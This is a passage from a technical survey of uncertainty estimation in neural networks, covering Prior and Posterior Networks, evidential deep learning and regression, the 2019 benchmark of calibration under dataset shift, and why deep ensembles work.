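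A flaw in the loss probably explains that failure. Malinin and Gales (2019) showed in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* that the flaw appears when classes overlap. Suppose half of a group of similar images are labeled 1 and half are labeled 2, with target parameters of (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1). The 2018 loss in effect averages the two target densities, which produces peaks at two corners. A single Dirichlet can cover both peaks only by spreading out, and the best fit has parameters of about (0.28, 0.28, 0.17). These sum to 0.73, which is even lower than the flat target's sum of 3, so the ambiguous images look extremely unfamiliar.

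Their remedy was to swap the two distributions in the KL divergence. The effective target then averages the parameters instead of the densities. In the example it becomes (51, 51, 1), a sharp peak midway between the two corners. On CIFAR-10, this change cut the classification error from 14.7% to 7.5%, compared with 6.6% for an ensemble of five networks. It also allowed training with 100 or more classes. The AUROC figures against the ensemble were:

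| Training data | Unfamiliar test images | Ensemble of five | Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.895 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.903 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.789 | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | 0.578 |

The comparison favours the Prior Network, because the ensemble was not trained on any unfamiliar data. Even so, a Prior Network trained with TinyImageNet as its unfamiliar data did little better than chance at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Malinin and Gales attributed this to the choice of unfamiliar data and to the classifier's limited accuracy. Choosing suitable unfamiliar data is difficult in practice, because nobody knows in advance what inputs the model will receive.

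The same method can use adversarial examples as the unfamiliar data. Malinin and Gales trained the network to classify them correctly but with a broad Dirichlet, then simulated an attacker who knew the defence and tried to change the predicted label without raising the uncertainty. They scored attacks on a scale where 0.5 means complete success. After 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the attacks reached 0.25 against the Prior Network and 0.5 against each of an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and dropout. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100, and they tested only one family of attacks. The results are evidence that Prior Networks make such attacks harder, but not that they prevent them.

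### Evidential Deep Learning

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, did without unfamiliar training data. They replaced the softmax function with one that sets negative outputs to zero, and interpreted the result as the evidence $e_k$ for each class. The other quantities follow directly:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1), \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

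Here $\hat p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $u$ is the uncertainty. Three cases with three classes show how they behave:

| Evidence | Dirichlet parameters | $S$ | Predicted probabilities | Uncertainty $u$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| (17, 0, 0) | (18, 1, 1) | 20 | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.15 | 0.57 bits |
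| (9, 9, 0) | (10, 10, 1) | 21 | (0.48, 0.48, 0.05) | 0.14 | 1.23 bits |

Evidence of (9, 9, 0) supports two classes equally, yet $u$ is slightly lower than for the confident prediction, because $u$ depends only on the total evidence and not on whether it conflicts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a lack of evidence vacuity and a conflict in the evidence dissonance. Someone who accepted predictions based on $u$ alone would accept this one even though the two classes are equally likely, so the entropy or the probabilities need checking as well.

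The loss for one training example is the expected Brier score of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k-\hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

The first term is the squared error of the average prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which falls as evidence accumulates. If the first class is correct, evidence of (17, 0, 0) gives a loss of 0.02, while no evidence at all gives a loss of 0.83. If the second class is correct, the loss for (17, 0, 0) is 1.72. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on logarithms, but found that they produced excessive evidence and less stable results.

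A penalty then discourages misleading evidence. It is the KL divergence from the predicted Dirichlet to the flat one, computed after setting the correct class's parameter to 1 to remove the evidence for that class. For evidence of (17, 0, 0), the penalty is zero if the first class is correct and 3.30 if the second is. Its weight rises from zero to one over the first ten passes through the data, because a strong early penalty could make the network give no evidence for any class. The penalty also applies to images that are truly ambiguous. Evidence of (9, 9, 0) has a penalty of 2.29 when the label is the first class, even if the image could equally well belong to the second.

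This loss has no term for inputs far from the training data. The network is meant to learn to link evidence to particular patterns, such as a large circle for the digit zero, and to find few of them in an unfamiliar image. Sensoy and colleagues illustrated the desired behaviour by gradually rotating a digit 1. An ordinary network confidently classified it as a 2 at angles between 60 and 100 degrees, and then as a 5. The evidential network's probabilities dropped sharply and its uncertainty rose after about 50 degrees.

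They ran two larger tests with unfamiliar classes. In one, they trained on digits and tested on letters. In the other, they trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs and ships, and tested on the other five. They compared the evidential network with an ordinary network, dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks. In both tests, the evidential network's predictions came closest to maximum entropy, and they based their claim of unprecedented success in detecting unfamiliar inputs on this result. Its accuracy on the five CIFAR-10 classes it was trained on was 83%, compared with 84% for dropout and 79% for the ensemble.

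But the entropy curves covered only unfamiliar images, so a network that was unsure about everything would also have done well on them. Sensoy and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that accuracy on familiar images rose as they discarded the more uncertain predictions. Comparing the network's AUROC with the ensemble's would have been a more direct test. On adversarial examples, the evidential network was much less confident in its wrong answers than the other methods tested. They left the ensemble out of this test because it had been trained on adversarial examples, so their claim of robustness does not extend to a comparison with ensembles.

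Researchers soon applied Dirichlet outputs to data other than images. Ulmer and colleagues list work from 2019 on predicting the next event in an irregularly timed sequence and work from 2020 on spoken language understanding.

### Deep Evidential Regression

For regression, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, needed a distribution over the mean and variance of a normal distribution. They used the normal-inverse-gamma distribution:

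$$\sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta), \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\gamma,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right)$$

The network outputs four numbers for each input. $\gamma$ is the predicted value, and $\nu$ acts like the number of observations behind it. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the noise variance (this $\alpha$ is a single number, unrelated to the Dirichlet parameters). The two uncertainties are

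$$\underbrace{\mathbb E[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}}, \qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

With $\gamma=10$, $\nu=2.5$, $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=2$, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is 0.4. An ensemble whose members all predict a variance of 1, with means of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, gives the same values. Lowering $\nu$ to 0.0625 raises the epistemic part to 16 without changing the aleatoric part.

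Averaging over all the possible means and variances gives a Student's t-distribution for the outcome:

$$p(y) = \mathrm{St}\!\left(y;\ \gamma,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\ 2\alpha\right)$$

The three arguments after $y$ are the centre, the squared scale and the degrees of freedom. In the example with $\nu=2.5$, the variance of this distribution is 1.4, the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. The main loss is the NLL of $y$ under this distribution.

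The penalty used for classification does not carry over, because the KL divergence to a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with no evidence is undefined. Amini and colleagues instead multiplied the size of the error by the total evidence:

$$\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$$

For an error of 2, the factor after $\lambda$ is 16 when $\nu=2.5$ and only 6.25 when $\nu=0.0625$, so the network can reduce the penalty by giving less evidence where its errors are large. The weight $\lambda$ has to be set by hand. In a test on a cubic curve, lowering $\lambda$ shrank the epistemic uncertainty outside the training range towards zero, while too high a value inflated the uncertainty. The penalty also responds to errors caused by noise, which are aleatoric. In a test where the noise was strongest in the middle of the data, using the error relative to the predicted spread kept the two kinds of uncertainty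 separate.

### Regression benchmarks and depth estimation

Amini and colleagues used nine of the ten regression datasets on which earlier papers had compared dropout and ensembles. Some of the NLL figures are:

| Dataset | Dropout | Ensemble | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 2.41 | 2.35 |
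| Protein structure | 2.89 | 2.83 | 2.63 |
| Concrete strength | 3.04 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

The evidential network had a lower NLL than the ensemble on seven of the nine datasets, and its NLL was at most 0.02 higher on the other two. The gap was many times the standard error only on the protein data. Amini and colleagues took the dropout and ensemble figures from the original papers, in which the networks had trained for only 40 passes. Longer training and tuning can greatly improve such figures, as Mukhoti and colleagues had shown for dropout. The heavier tails of the t-distribution may also explain part of the advantage, since losses based on it tend to give better likelihoods even without a second-order distribution. The results show that evidential regression is competitive with ensembles on small problems, but they are weak evidence that it is better.

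Estimating depth from a single photograph was a harder test. The training set had more than 27,000 images of indoor scenes, each with the measured distance at every pixel, and the network output its four numbers for every pixel. Amini and colleagues trained each model three times and compared it on unseen scenes:

| Measure | Dropout, five passes | Ensemble of five | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
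| Root mean squared error | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| NLL | −1.23 | −1.08 | −1.13 |
| Time per prediction | 0.031 s | 0.010 s | 0.003 s |
| Trainable weights | 7.8 million | 39.2 million | 7.8 million |

The differences in NLL were well within the reported spread. Calibration error, which compares stated with observed coverage, was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. The claim of better calibration on complex images is based on this one task. The claim about speed is better supported, since one network needs less computation than five. The measured speedup was less than fivefold because the ensemble members ran in parallel.

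Amini and colleagues also tested the depth networks, trained only on indoor scenes, on outdoor driving scenes. The evidential network's uncertainty rose clearly, about as much as the other methods' did. It also rose steadily as they made stronger adversarial changes to indoor images. In their response to the paper's reviewers, they agreed that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data and relied on these experiments instead.

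### Posterior Networks

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, tried to build in the missing link between evidence and training data. They objected that no collection of unfamiliar examples can represent everything outside the training distribution, and that a Prior Network can assign unlimited evidence to inputs it has never seen. Their method limits the total:

1. An encoder network turns the input into a short list of numbers $z$, typically six.
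2. For each class $k$, a density model estimates how common $z$ is among the training examples of that class.
3. The evidence for the class is this density multiplied by $N_k$, the number of training examples in the class.

The Dirichlet parameters are therefore

$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\,p(z \mid k)$$

If a class has 1,000 examples, a density of 0.05 gives evidence of 50 and a density of 0.00001 gives evidence of 0.01. Because a density integrates to one, the evidence for a class integrates to $N_k$ over all values of $z$, so more evidence in one region means less elsewhere. The density model is a normalizing flow, which transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping its total probability at one. The encoder and the flows train together, without unfamiliar data. However, the limit on total evidence applies to the values of $z$, so the encoder could still place an unfamiliar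 input among familiar ones.

Charpentier and colleagues compared this with an ensemble of ten networks and a Prior Network that used random noise as its unfamiliar data. They scored detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect score is 1, as with AUROC, but the chance level depends on the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar inputs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Ensemble | Prior Network | Posterior Network |
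|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor currents | Two classes left out of training | 0.506 | 0.381 | 0.887 |
| Handwritten digits | Japanese characters | 0.965 | 0.538 | 0.946 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.968 | 0.722 | 0.972 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing, with pixel values up to 255 times too large | 0.377 | 0.090 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.751 | 0.554 | 0.756 |

The large gains came from tabular data and from inputs in the wrong numerical range, and a simple check of the input values would also catch the out-of-range inputs. On ordinary images, the ensemble was about as good. On CIFAR-10, it was ahead, at 0.801 against 0.760, when they scored inputs by the confidence of the averaged prediction instead of the variance between members. Whether their claim of state-of-the-art detection holds therefore depends heavily on the type of data. The results do support their criticism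 of Prior Networks. When they trained one with clothing as its unfamiliar data, it detected clothing perfectly but scored only 0.781 on Japanese characters.

Removing the density model lowered the score on motor currents from 0.887 to 0.312. Shortening the flow from six transformations to two raised the score to 0.980, while replacing the flow with a mixture of six normal distributions lowered the score to 0.606. Such choices are difficult to tune without unfamiliar data to test them on.

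Charpentier and colleagues also claimed better calibration under dataset shift. To test this, they applied 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 photographs, each at five strengths. As the corruption increased, the Posterior Network's evidence fell more than the corresponding measure for the other methods. But they reported only the changes in evidence and accuracy, which do not show whether the predicted probabilities still matched the observed frequencies.

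## The 2019 test of calibration under dataset shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues at Google measured whether predicted probabilities still match observed frequencies when photographs become blurred or noisy. They compared seven methods on images, text, advertising data and bacterial DNA. They argued that shifted data make the more useful test. Recalibration already gives good results on data like the training set, but it can fail after even a mild change in the inputs.

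The 2019 test did not include evidential networks. It covered only methods that differ just in how they estimate uncertainty, and excluded methods that, like Prior Networks, rely on examples of unfamiliar data, because a fair comparison would have been difficult.

### Seven methods and their costs

The baseline was the softmax probabilities of a plain network. The other methods were temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of ten networks, mean-field variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they treat only the last layer as random. In the table below, $m$ is the computation or storage needed for the plain network, $d$ is the amount needed for its last layer alone, and $k$ is the number of ensemble members or random passes.

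| Method | Computation per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | $m$ | $m$ |
| Temperature scaling | $m$ | $m$ |
| Last-layer dropout | $m + d(k-1)$ | $m$ |
| Last-layer variational inference | $m + d(k-1)$ | $m + d$ |
| Dropout | $km$ | $m$ |
| Variational inference | $km$ | $2m$ |
| Ensemble | $km$ | $km$ |

The value of $k$ differed between methods. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, dropout used 128 passes per prediction, while the ensemble had ten members. Dropout therefore needed nearly 13 times as much computation per prediction as the ensemble, although it took a tenth of the storage. Dropout would probably have done almost as well with far fewer passes, since the gains on CIFAR-10 became small beyond five.

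Ovadia and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate and dropout rate by automated search to maximize log-likelihood on held-out data. They did not do this for ImageNet, which may have hurt some methods more than others.

### Six kinds of data

| Training data | Network | Shifted inputs | Inputs from unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet | Digits rotated or moved sideways | Letters |
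| CIFAR-10 photographs | 20-layer ResNet | 16 corruptions at 5 severities | House numbers |
| ImageNet photographs | 50-layer ResNet | 16 corruptions at 5 severities | None |
| Posts from 10 newsgroups | Small LSTM, which reads a text word by word | None | Posts from 10 other newsgroups; unrelated text |
| Criteo ad clicks | Three hidden layers | Scrambled categories | None |
| DNA from 10 classes of bacteria | Convolutional network | None | DNA from 60 other classes |

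(Ovadia and colleagues call the posts from the other newsgroups shifted data, but none of the classifier's labels is correct for them.)

The Criteo data come from a public contest to predict whether someone will click on an online ad. They contain 37 million examples with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and about a quarter of the examples are clicks. To create a shift, Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the categorical values with random new ones, raising the probability of replacement step by step. This roughly imitates a live system, in which categories appear and disappear.

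### The corrupted photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities, and made a CIFAR-10 version as well. The corruptions imitate noise, blur, bad weather and digital processing, with examples such as grain from poor light, blur from a moving camera, frost on a lens and JPEG compression. Some corruptions, such as fog, vary from image to image.

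Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because a network trained on a particular kind of noise would look more robust than it is. They supplied four extra corruptions for tuning. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian blur, one of the extras.

The original benchmark scored only accuracy. For corruption $c$, let $E_{s,c}$ be a classifier's error rate at severity $s$. Its corruption error compares the total over the five severities with that of AlexNet, an older and weaker network:

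$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

If a classifier's error rates are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, the classifier's corruption error is $250/350$, or 71%. A 50-layer ResNet averaged 76.7% over the 15 corruptions. Most of its improvement over AlexNet came from better accuracy on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared only the increase in errors caused by corruption, the ResNet scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

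Ovadia and colleagues also computed ECE, NLL and the Brier score on the same kinds of corrupted images to see whether confidence fell along with accuracy.

### Calibration error on corrupted images

Each combination of corruption and severity is a separate test set, so there were 80 corrupted sets for CIFAR-10 and 80 for ImageNet. The table gives quartiles of the ECE across these sets:

| Data | ECE | Plain | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
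|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew more severe. On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the plain network's confidence and accuracy differed by about 29 percentage points or more on average. The ensemble's upper quartile was much lower, at 11.0 points, but a user who trusted its probabilities on such images would still be badly misled.

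Good calibration on clean images did not predict good calibration on corrupted ones. Most methods had similarly low ECE when there was little or no corruption, and large differences appeared only at higher severities. Dropout had a smaller lower-quartile ECE than the ensemble, as did temperature scaling on CIFAR-10. ECE on clean test images would therefore have given little reason to spend the extra compute on an ensemble.

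A reviewer of the paper by Ovadia and colleagues suggested that variational inference and dropout lose calibration under shift because they are approximations, and that exact Bayesian inference would not. The experiments can't settle this, because none of the methods computes the exact posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already doubted that exact Bayesian averaging would be robust to shift.

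### Why one temperature was not enough

Temperature scaling fits a single number, the temperature, to clean held-out data, and the right temperature can change when the inputs do. Suppose a two-class network is 95% confident on clean images but right only 90% of the time. A temperature of 1.34 corrects this exactly. On blurred images, the same network is 85% confident and right 65% of the time. The fitted temperature lowers its confidence to 78%, which removes about a third of the gap. Removing all of it would take a temperature of 2.8, which can't be determined from clean data.

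The results for corrupted photographs are consistent with this. Temperature scaling helped, but the ECE still rose steeply with severity. On the Criteo data, temperature scaling gave a worse ECE, NLL and Brier score than no correction at every reported quartile. A fitted temperature below 1 would explain this. The click network trained for only one pass through the data, so it may have been slightly underconfident on clean examples. Correcting that would raise its confidence, which worsens the scores once scrambling lowers the accuracy.

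Temperature scaling improved every reported quartile of all three scores on the corrupted photographs. Ovadia and colleagues later wrote on Google's research blog that it often made things worse on shifted data, which is true of the click data but misleading for the photographs. It is safer to conclude that recalibrating on clean data usually leaves a large error under strong shift and occasionally adds to it.

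### Proper scores for the same models

Because ECE can be low for an uninformative model, the proper scores are the better basis for ranking the methods. The medians over the shifted test sets were:

| Data | Score | Plain | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Brier | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10 | NLL | 1.120 | 0.871 | 0.771 | 0.653 |
| ImageNet | Brier | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
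| ImageNet | NLL | 2.912 | 2.837 | 3.046 | 2.446 |
| Criteo | Brier | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.366 |
| Criteo | NLL | 0.788 | 0.829 | 0.577 | 0.552 |

The ensemble had the best median in every row. This is stronger evidence for the ensemble than the ECE figures are, although part of its advantage comes from its higher accuracy, which improves both scores.

The paper's tables contain two oddities. The NLL quartiles for CIFAR-10 are in reverse order, so the plain network has 2.356 in the row for the 25th percentile and 0.578 in the row for the 75th. The medians are unaffected, and the ImageNet and Criteo rows are in the right order. The Brier scores also don't match the paper's formula, which divides by the number of classes and would limit the score to 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for ImageNet. The printed values are far above those limits, so they must be sums over the classes.

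On the Criteo data, a forecaster who gave every advertisement a 25% chance of a click would have a Brier score of $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75$, or about 0.38. At the median level of scrambling, the plain network was no better than this, and the ensemble was only slightly better. So the ensemble was the best of the methods tested there, but its predictions had lost most of their value.

### Five members and a wider network

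Ovadia and colleagues also varied the size of the ensemble, up to 50 members on CIFAR-10. Results kept improving as the ensemble grew, but five members gave most of the gain. This agrees with what Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found on clean ImageNet images.

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as the other models, so a reviewer asked whether extra capacity alone explained the result. In response, Ovadia and colleagues trained plain and dropout networks with twice as many filters in each layer. Under medium and strong corruption of CIFAR-10, these wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals.

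Doubling the number of filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, because the weights in a layer connect every incoming filter to every outgoing one. The wider network was therefore less than half the size of the full ensemble. But it was about as large as four members, and an ensemble of four already provides much of the benefit. If only the number of weights mattered, the wider network should have shown at least some improvement.

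It is less clear how far this extends beyond one small ResNet. On ImageNet, Hendrycks and Dietterich had found that larger versions of two other designs, DenseNet and ResNeXt, made fewer errors on corrupted images. The mean corruption error fell from 73.4% to 66.4% for DenseNet and from 68.2% to 62.2% for ResNeXt. They measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the larger networks were also better calibrated.

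### Where ensembles did not lead

On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method on the ordinary test set, but it had the best (lowest) Brier score by a clear margin when the digits were strongly rotated or displaced. The methods had similar accuracy on rotated or displaced digits. Variational inference scored better because it was less confident overall and its high-confidence predictions were more often right.

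Variational inference was less successful on larger problems. To make it work on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues had to remove batch normalisation, treat only one layer in each block of the network as random, and tune the starting values carefully. It then did respectably, with a median Brier score of 0.363, between those of dropout and temperature scaling. The researchers could not get good results on ImageNet or with the text network. On Criteo, variational inference had a Brier score of 0.512 and an ECE of 0.254 at every quartile. A network that always predicted "no click" with near certainty would score about the same.

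The reviewers asked why variational inference performed best only on digits. It is difficult to train, which explains its poor results elsewhere but not why it beat ensembles on the easiest dataset. Rankings of methods on digits are a poor guide to their rankings on other data, as were rankings on the ten small regression datasets.

On CIFAR-10, dropout had a lower median ECE than the ensemble (0.034 against 0.037). A gap that small could easily depend on the choice of bins, and the ensemble was well ahead on both proper scores. On ImageNet, dropout's median ECE was less than half the plain network's, but its Brier score and NLL were both worse. Its probabilities were better calibrated but less informative, which ECE alone would not show. The missing tuning may partly explain dropout's results on ImageNet.

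The Criteo results are a more serious exception. Median ECE there was 0.085 for dropout, 0.097 for the plain network and 0.100 for the ensemble, so the ensemble brought no improvement by this measure. Dropout also overtook it on the Brier score once scrambling affected more than 60% of the categorical values. By the reliability part of the Brier score, however, the ensemble was better calibrated than the other methods over most of the range. Reliability squares the gaps between stated and observed frequencies, so a few large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. This may explain why the two measures disagree, but their disagreement makes the ensemble's calibration on these data hard to judge.

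### Unfamiliar text and bacteria

Ovadia and colleagues compared the entropy and confidence of each method's predictions on inputs from unknown classes. Most methods remained very confident when digit classifiers received letters. When CIFAR-10 classifiers received house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy, even though it was mediocre on corrupted photographs. A higher temperature also raises entropy on familiar images, so the higher entropy is not evidence of better detection.

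The newsgroup test is more informative, because it includes posts that resemble the training data. The plain classifier was right on 95.5% of posts from the ten groups it was trained on. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on posts from the other ten groups, and it also had the best accuracy at a given confidence when Ovadia and colleagues mixed posts from both sets. The two last-layer methods did worse than the plain network, with more confident mistakes. They also did worse on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on house numbers, so the computation saved by restricting the randomness to the last layer doesn't seem worth the worse results.

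Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) created the DNA data for *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* because they wanted a test closer to real use than telling one image collection from another. A laboratory that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments will keep receiving species that nobody has catalogued. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60 to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria. They split the classes by date of discovery, so a classifier trains on ten classes known before 2011 and the test adds 60 discovered after 2016. Each input is a fragment of 250 DNA letters, a typical length for current sequencing machines.

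The classifiers compared by Ovadia and colleagues correctly labelled about 80% of the fragments from known classes. On a mixture of known and unknown bacteria, ensembles again did best, followed by dropout. But even among the ensembles' predictions with confidence above 0.9, fewer than 65% were correct, though the figure depends on the share of unknown bacteria in the mixture.

A larger ensemble would not have helped much. Ren and colleagues measured how well confidence separates known from unknown bacteria, and the AUROC was 0.634 for one network, 0.682 for an ensemble of five and 0.695 for an ensemble of twenty. Their own method reached 0.755. It uses a model that predicts each DNA letter from the ones before it, which gives a probability for the whole fragment. That probability alone reached only 0.626, because it depends heavily on how common the letters G and C are. Ren and colleagues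 therefore divide it by the probability from a second model, trained on fragments with some letters randomly replaced. The second model learns the overall mix of letters but few of the finer patterns, so the division removes much of the effect of that mix. Unlike the ensembles, their method needed unknown bacteria to tune its settings, and these came from an intermediate period, between 2011 and 2016.

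### New photographs and pretrained networks

All of the image shifts in the 2019 experiments were artificial, and real changes are often subtler. Ovadia and colleagues mention networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks' performance varied greatly between hospitals, partly because of small differences in how the hospitals took the images, which adding fog or noise would not reproduce.

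*Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with four of the same researchers, shows that a remedy can work on artificial corruptions and fail elsewhere. Nado and colleagues traced overconfidence on corrupted images to signals inside the network that leave the range they had during training. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each signal and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and both normally stay fixed after training. If $\mu$ is 0 and $\sigma$ is 1, and fog moves the typical signal to 3, the next layer receives values around 3, which it rarely received during training. Nado and colleagues recomputed $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each batch of new images. This brings the values back to around 0 without needing labels, and a batch of 100 images was enough.

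Computing the batch-normalization mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from each test batch improved calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and on scrambled Criteo data. It also cut the mean corruption error of a 50-layer ResNet to 60.3%. But on ImageNet-v2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test images, it lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% and worsened the Brier score, although the ECE improved. On a network pretrained with 300 million images, it worsened both accuracy and calibration under corruption. Nado and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained many images resembling the corrupted ones, so the stored values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ were better than estimates from a small batch.

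The advantage of ensembles did survive the move to new photographs. On ImageNet-v2, with ordinary batch normalisation, Nado and colleagues measured these scores:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score, summed over classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.0% | 0.085 | 0.514 |
| Temperature scaling | 62.0% | 0.080 | 0.513 |
| Ensemble of ten | 65.5% | 0.020 | 0.464 |

Temperature scaling removed almost none of the calibration error, even though the new photographs look much like the old ones. This result comes from one dataset and one type of network, but it supports the 2019 ranking on photographs without added noise or blur. ImageNet-A contains much harder natural photographs, which researchers selected because classifiers get them wrong. On these, a single network had an accuracy of 1.8% and an ECE of 0.41.

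Ovadia and colleagues trained modest networks from scratch, so their results may not hold for newer models pretrained on hundreds of millions of varied images, which may respond quite differently to blur or fog. *Uncertainty Baselines* (2021) added tests with larger image networks, the pretrained language model BERT, retinal photographs and toxic comments, and later studies checked whether the 2019 ranking holds for newer models. The 2019 experiments covered only classification, so they give no evidence on whether regression intervals keep their coverage when the inputs change.

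## Why ensembles work, 2019 to 2026

By the end of 2019, deep ensembles had beaten approximate Bayesian networks in most tests under dataset shift, but it was unclear why. The members of an ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Researchers later studied whether these differences make the members disagree in a useful way, whether an ensemble is a rough Bayesian average, and whether one better network would do just as well.

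### Separate starts and different errors

A loss landscape is the training loss viewed as a surface over all possible weights, and training moves downhill on it from a random start. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, proposed that different starts lead to solutions that make different errors. The usual Bayesian approximations explore only the weights near one solution, where the networks behave alike.

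To test this, they took a trained network and sampled others near it in four ways: by moving in random directions, by applying dropout, and by drawing from two kinds of normal distribution fitted to the weights late in training. They compared these with networks trained from new random starts. Their measure of diversity was

$$\frac{\text{share of test images on which two networks choose different labels}}{\text{error rate of the sampled network}}$$

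Disagreement is divided by the error rate because less accurate networks disagree more anyway. Suppose two networks each label 90% of images correctly in a ten-class problem. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 19% of images, and dividing by the 10% error rate would give a diversity of 1.9. Now suppose the second network instead copies the first and changes some labels at random. Changing 2.25% of the labels would lower its accuracy to 88%, and its diversity would be only 0.19 (2.25% divided by 12%).

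On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, training networks from new random starts gave a better combination of accuracy and diversity than any of the sampling methods, though the networks' errors were not fully independent. The gap grew with harder problems and stronger networks. Fort and colleagues also showed images of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, using five networks per method. They added up each network's KL divergence from the average prediction, a sum proportional to mutual information.

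| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Normal distribution with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Normal distribution with independent weights | 0.034 |

The method in the last row makes the same independence assumption as mean-field variational inference. Averaging five nearly identical predictions cannot reduce overconfidence much, so these figures are consistent with the 2019 results under shift, but they don't prove that disagreement caused those results.

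A straight line between two solutions crosses a region of high loss, but earlier researchers had found curved paths between them along which the loss stays low. Fort and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changes along such a curved path, while the predictions change a great deal.

### Ensembles as Bayesian averages

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that ensembles are a good way to do what Bayesian methods attempt. A sample from a new region of weights can considerably change an estimate of the exact Bayesian average, while another sample from a region already covered adds little.

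As an invented example, suppose one region of weight space has 70% of the posterior probability and its networks predict a 0.9 chance of disease, while another has 30% and its networks predict 0.3. The exact average is 0.72. A method that samples only from the first region gives about 0.9, however many samples it draws. An ensemble with one member in each region gives 0.6, which is closer to the exact average even though it weights the two regions equally.

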